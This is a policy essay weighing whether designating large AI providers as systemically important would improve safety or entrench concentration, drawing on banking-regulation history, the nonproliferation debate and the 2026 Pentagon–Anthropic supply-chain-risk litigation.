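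A provider needs to be ready both to restore service and to secure its model weights, and which comes first depends on the model. Harbor's small model would do limited harm if it leaked, so the successor should restore the payment agents as soon as it can do so safely. Summit is an invented developer of very large models for a few research laboratories. Its customers can manage without it for a few weeks, but nobody could recall a stolen model, so the trustee should disconnect the servers on Friday night and account for every copy of the weights before anyone discusses a sale.

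## Would designation make concentrated AI safer or entrench it?

Designation could make concentrated AI safer or entrench it, depending on the rules that come with it. If regulators made the largest AI providers prepare for failure and helped customers switch, AI would become safer without becoming more concentrated. If governments also restricted who may build advanced models, designated companies would face less competition and their customers would have fewer alternatives. Banking history only weakly supports either prediction. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised another concern, that officials could use a designation to pressure a company into conceding on an unrelated issue.

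### The case against keeping AI in a few hands

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use the term for export controls on chips, licenses to build or release powerful models, and bans on open-weight models.

Critics expect licensing and data center inspections to fail. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and a government or rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals would ignore the licenses, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centers as better methods and cheaper hardware lower the cost of training.

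Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nonproliferation would be dangerous if it worked. With fewer models, more products would depend on each one, and an attacker who found a flaw in a model could exploit it in all those products. They compare this to the worms that spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if someone stole one. Only researchers at the few companies with these models would have the access needed for safety research.

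They would rather build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Against biological weapons, that means controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether an attacker learned from an AI model or a library. Against hacking, it means giving defenders the same tools as attackers. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

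Unlike nonproliferation, designating one company doesn't stop others from competing with it. But a regulator that has learned to supervise three companies may not welcome a fourth, and those three will have good reason to oppose a new competitor too.

### What a short list makes easier

Supporters of nonproliferation can answer that a few well-supervised companies are easier to secure than many unsupervised ones. A thief needs to succeed only once. If three companies hold the most capable models and each has a 1 percent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 3 percent. If 30 companies hold such models and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one theft is about 79 percent.

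A supervised provider can also correct its mistakes by banning a user, adding a safeguard or withdrawing a model, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Delaying a release of weights can therefore be sensible even when the danger is uncertain. A government can allow the release later if the model turns out to be harmless, but it can't undo a release if the model turns out to help people make weapons.

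Narayanan and Kapoor reply that waiting gains a few months at most, because open-weight models are never far behind. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a few months would help. A few months is long enough to fix a flaw in widely used software, but not to replace the old computers in every hospital.

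They also fear that restrictions would escalate. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to stop open-weight releases, then control access to commercial models, and perhaps approve each new product. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, but they see no comparable bottleneck for AI.

The underlying disagreement is about which danger is worst. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people who use AI for their own ends. They acknowledge that central control might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that spreading AI widely could make one harder to control. They doubt a compromise between the two approaches would work. Somebody who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is likely will accept a good deal of market concentration to prevent it, and evidence about outages won't change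 their mind.

### Are concentrated banking systems safer?

Economists have had a similar argument about banks, and NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* summarizes both sides. Large banks may be safer because they are more diversified, more profitable and easier to monitor, or more dangerous because they expect a rescue and are too complicated to oversee.

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank concentration, competition, and crises*, compared 69 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held more of the assets. This seems to support a short list, but a lack of competition doesn't seem to explain the greater stability, because they found in related work that rules and institutions that helped banks compete also went with fewer crises. They suggest that concentrated systems tend to have larger banks with more varied loans.

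A bank that lends to farmers, shops and shipping companies can survive a bad harvest because its other loans are still being repaid, but an AI provider that serves the same three industries with a single model exposes all of them to the same error. As the provider expands into more industries, its revenue depends less on any one of them, but an error in the model can affect more customers at once.

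The study's data also end in 1997, so they don't cover October 2008, when the three banks that dominated Iceland's financial system all collapsed within a week. The study measured how often crises happened, so it can't rule out that concentrated systems have fewer but larger ones. Beck and Demirgüç-Kunt also did not find that official capital rules made crises less likely, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy bank regulation, although their data predate the rules for G-SIBs.

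Canada is the favorite example of a safe, concentrated banking system. *The Canadian Banking Fallacy*, by Boone and Johnson, reports that the country's five big banks all made a profit in 2009, that none had needed an explicit bailout, and that no Canadian bank collapsed even in the Great Depression. Boone and Johnson object when Americans use this record to defend their own giant banks.

There are good reasons to be careful with the Canadian example. The Canadian government insures many of the riskier mortgages, and during the crisis its housing agency gave lenders cash by buying about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from them. Customers also paid for the stability. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Way of the North* describes Canadian retail banking as an oligopoly that tolerates little opposition. The government also stopped the industry from becoming more concentrated in 1998, when the finance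 minister, Paul Martin, blocked two mergers that would have reduced the five largest banks to three.

Canada's experience shows that a country with a few large banks can avoid a crisis, at least with strict supervision and public insurance, but it can't show that concentration was the reason. Canada's decision to block mergers between its large banks is probably the most useful part for AI, because a government can supervise a small group of companies without letting them buy one another.

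In the United States, designation doesn't appear to have made the biggest banks much more dominant. The four largest held about 45 percent of commercial banking assets in 2016, roughly the same as in 2010. Small banks kept disappearing, and the number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from about 7,700 at the end of 2010 to fewer than 4,500 at the end of 2024. But that decline began in the 1980s, long before anyone published a list of systemically important banks.

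AI is already much more concentrated than banking. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 88 percent of the revenue from foundation models. Rules that merely preserved existing market shares, as the American bank rules seem to have done, would leave these three companies dominating the market.

### Is the label a prize or a burden?

Being officially too big to fail can make a bank more valuable. In September 1984, a few months after the rescue of Continental Illinois, the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that regulators would not let the largest banks fail. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) found that share prices rose at the banks investors thought he meant and fell at banks left out.

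That announcement promised protection without new duties, while the later G-SIB list brought both. *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) found that news of the stricter rules lowered the value of the affected banks, but that the official publication of their names partly offset the loss. Investors may have read the list as a sign of future rescues, or they may just have been glad to know which banks were on it, and share prices don't show which explanation is right.

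American companies that were not banks treated designation as a burden. MetLife's shares rose about 5 percent on the day in March 2016 when a judge struck down its designation. General Electric's rose about 11 percent on the day in April 2015 when it announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. GE said that large lenders dependent on market funding could no longer earn an acceptable return, and it planned from the start to ask FSOC to end GE Capital's designation. GE also had older reasons to sell, since GE Capital had needed federal debt guarantees during the financial crisis.

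But much of GE Capital's business survived. Wells Fargo, itself a G-SIB, bought roughly $30 billion of its lending operations. An AI provider could similarly escape designation by selling the part of its business that customers depend on to a larger rival. Regulators who counted only designated companies would see an improvement, even though customers would depend on fewer companies than before. Regulators would therefore have to review such sales before ending a designation.

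For AI providers, designation might matter more to customers than to lenders. A hospital manager choosing between two models may pick the one whose maker the government watches, because nobody will blame her for that choice. Designation would then increase customers' dependence on the provider, which was the reason for designating it. British regulators have tried to prevent this by forbidding critical third parties to suggest that designation means regulatory approval, but customers can still infer approval from a public list.

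### Rules that only large companies can afford

Some costs of regulation hardly depend on a company's size. If designation required $50 million a year for auditors, security staff and recovery exercises, a provider with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.25 percent of it on compliance, and one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. Applying the rules to both would protect the large company from competition by the small one.

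Mehta would tie the requirements to a developer's capability and footprint, which would spare small and open-source projects. But with a single threshold, a provider just below it could face a new bill of $50 million for signing one more large customer, so it might turn the customer away. Requirements that rise in steps, as the surcharges for banks do, would reduce this problem.

Harbor, the hypothetical provider of payment agents, is a harder case. Its customers depend on it heavily, so a regime based on dependence should cover it, even though it isn't a very large company. The reserve needed to keep its service running for 60 days would be $180 million, almost a third of its annual research spending. A regulator could let it build the reserve over several years, or accept a smaller one if its customers proved they could switch providers faster.

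Very few new banks opened in the United States in the years after the 2008 crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?*, a 2014 paper by Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich, estimated that low interest rates and weak demand explained at least three-quarters of the decline, although many bankers blamed the new rules. Similarly, the cost of training a leading AI model may keep out far more companies than a $50 million compliance bill would.

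A subtler danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A regulator of advanced AI needs people who understand the newest models, and most of them work for the designated companies or hope to. It also gets most of its information from those companies. If they say a rule is technically impossible, the regulator may have no independent expert to ask.

To promote resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having several regulators, ideally in competition with one another. This might also make capture harder, because a company would have to win over more than one agency. In banking, however, competition gave one regulator a reason to be lenient. Before 2008 an American lender could often change its regulator by changing its charter, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched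 to it in 2007. Congress later abolished the agency. Several agencies could examine the same AI provider without this problem, as long as the provider couldn't choose among them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also misuse its power over a company it has designated. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest test so far of how a government might use an official label against a leading AI provider, though it didn't involve a designation for systemic importance.

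American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with the company on February 24, 2026, and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense, and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

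More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

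Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, produced after two of the three measures. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other model whose workings are opaque. A week after the ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

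The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The case was still open in November, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

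The Pentagon was right to worry about depending on one supplier. A customer that builds its operations on one company's model is exposed if that company refuses to serve it, and the military has more at stake than most customers. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also found in her order that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but its measures went much further and affected what other companies bought.

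At one meeting, Hegseth threatened to call the same company both a danger and indispensable. He could have used either label to press for the same concession. A regime for systemically important providers would give officials quieter ways to apply pressure, such as scheduling another stress test, delaying approval of a recovery plan or ordering a company to keep a model available. A company would find it harder to prove retaliation in a dispute over a recovery plan than after a furious post by the president.

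Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Anthropic designation as an example of the government control they fear. CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

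The case also shows that a government could cause the kind of failure designation is meant to prevent. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the measures, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." But Anthropic has 40 percent of the market in Ramzanali's figures, so the harm might not be contained. If the measures had crippled the company, its customers would have lost their service too. An AI law could limit bans on providers, as the British law on critical third parties does, and make officials consider customers first.

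Congress could also define the grounds for designation, require notice and written reasons, and limit the regulator's orders to keeping services running and models secure. FSOC's procedure had some of these features, and MetLife used them to overturn its designation in court. These protections would help less if a president relied on a separate national security law, where judges tend to defer to the government.

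### What the alternatives would do

Congress could also try to make the largest providers less important. Ramzanali proposes separating companies that make AI models from companies that own data centers and chip businesses. He bases the proposal on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks and forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split in two. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Nvidia would give up its investments in AI companies. An AI provider could still rent computing power, but its supplier could not own a stake in the provider.

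Ramzanali expects cloud and chip companies to have less reason to subsidize risky AI projects if they are independent of AI providers. Separation would also cut some of the links that spread losses between companies. It wouldn't do much about outages, because several providers could still rent from the same cloud. Providers would also lose rich backers such as Google, which guaranteed the financing of a data center for Anthropic. Separation has limits even in finance. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were already independent investment banks in the 2008 crisis, and AIG was an insurer.

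Ramzanali takes a different approach, with utility-style rules that would require providers of foundation models to treat customers equally and make their products work with others. Equal treatment would address the danger that a financially healthy provider cuts off a business for starting to compete with it, which capital and cash reserves don't address.

However, a duty to serve everyone would make misuse harder to stop. A provider has to be able to refuse a customer it suspects of planning an attack, even before the customer has broken any law. A careless rule could also settle the Pentagon's dispute in the Pentagon's favor, since a duty to serve all lawful uses is what Hegseth demanded. Congress could instead forbid providers to discriminate against competitors but let them refuse dangerous uses.

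Portability, meaning common standards that let customers move their work to another provider, shortens the time customers go without service. It also helps banned users move. Providers could warn one another about these users, as American banks are allowed to do when they suspect money laundering.

| Policy | Single points of failure | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Designation with duties to keep services running | Failures do less damage, but customers still rely on the same few models | Helps only if the duties also cover security and monitoring |
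| Nonproliferation | Fewer alternatives when a provider fails | Delays the spread of dangerous abilities |
| Separating models from data centers | Weaker financial links, but shared clouds remain | Little direct effect |
| Utility-style rules | Providers can't cut off customers who compete with them | Providers may have to serve dangerous users unless the law makes an exception |
| Portability | Customers recover faster, unless rival models share the fault | Banned users can move too |
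| Support for open-weight models | Copies keep working if the developer fails, but may share a flaw | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |

### Which policies fit together?

Designation is best combined with portability. Designation identifies the providers whose failure would cause harm, and portability reduces that harm. A dependence score and a reserve based on switching time both reward providers for making it easier for customers to leave, which also helps new competitors win those customers.

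Portability helps customers of a failed provider only if the remaining providers have the capacity to serve them. If one of four equal providers fails, the other three each need 33 percent more capacity to serve everyone. If one of two fails, the other has to double in size. If a government licensed only two companies to build advanced models, customers could find it impossible to switch in an emergency, even under excellent switching rules.

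The government can also support open-weight models while strictly controlling the most dangerous ones, if it keeps the two groups apart. It could pay to maintain an open-weight model that hospitals and small banks use as a backup, because a model that processes records gives criminals little help. It could delay the release of a model like those of Summit, the invented developer of very large models, while evaluators test it and defenders prepare. Limiting the delay, perhaps to 90 days unless a court extended it, would partly address the fear that temporary restrictions become permanent. But 90 days might not be enough for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, and no gain in portability would justify releasing it.

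Strict nonproliferation would make a promise of no bailouts less credible. If the law allowed only two companies in the market and one ran out of money, its customers would have no adequate replacement. The government would have helped create that situation, and few lenders would believe it would let the company close.
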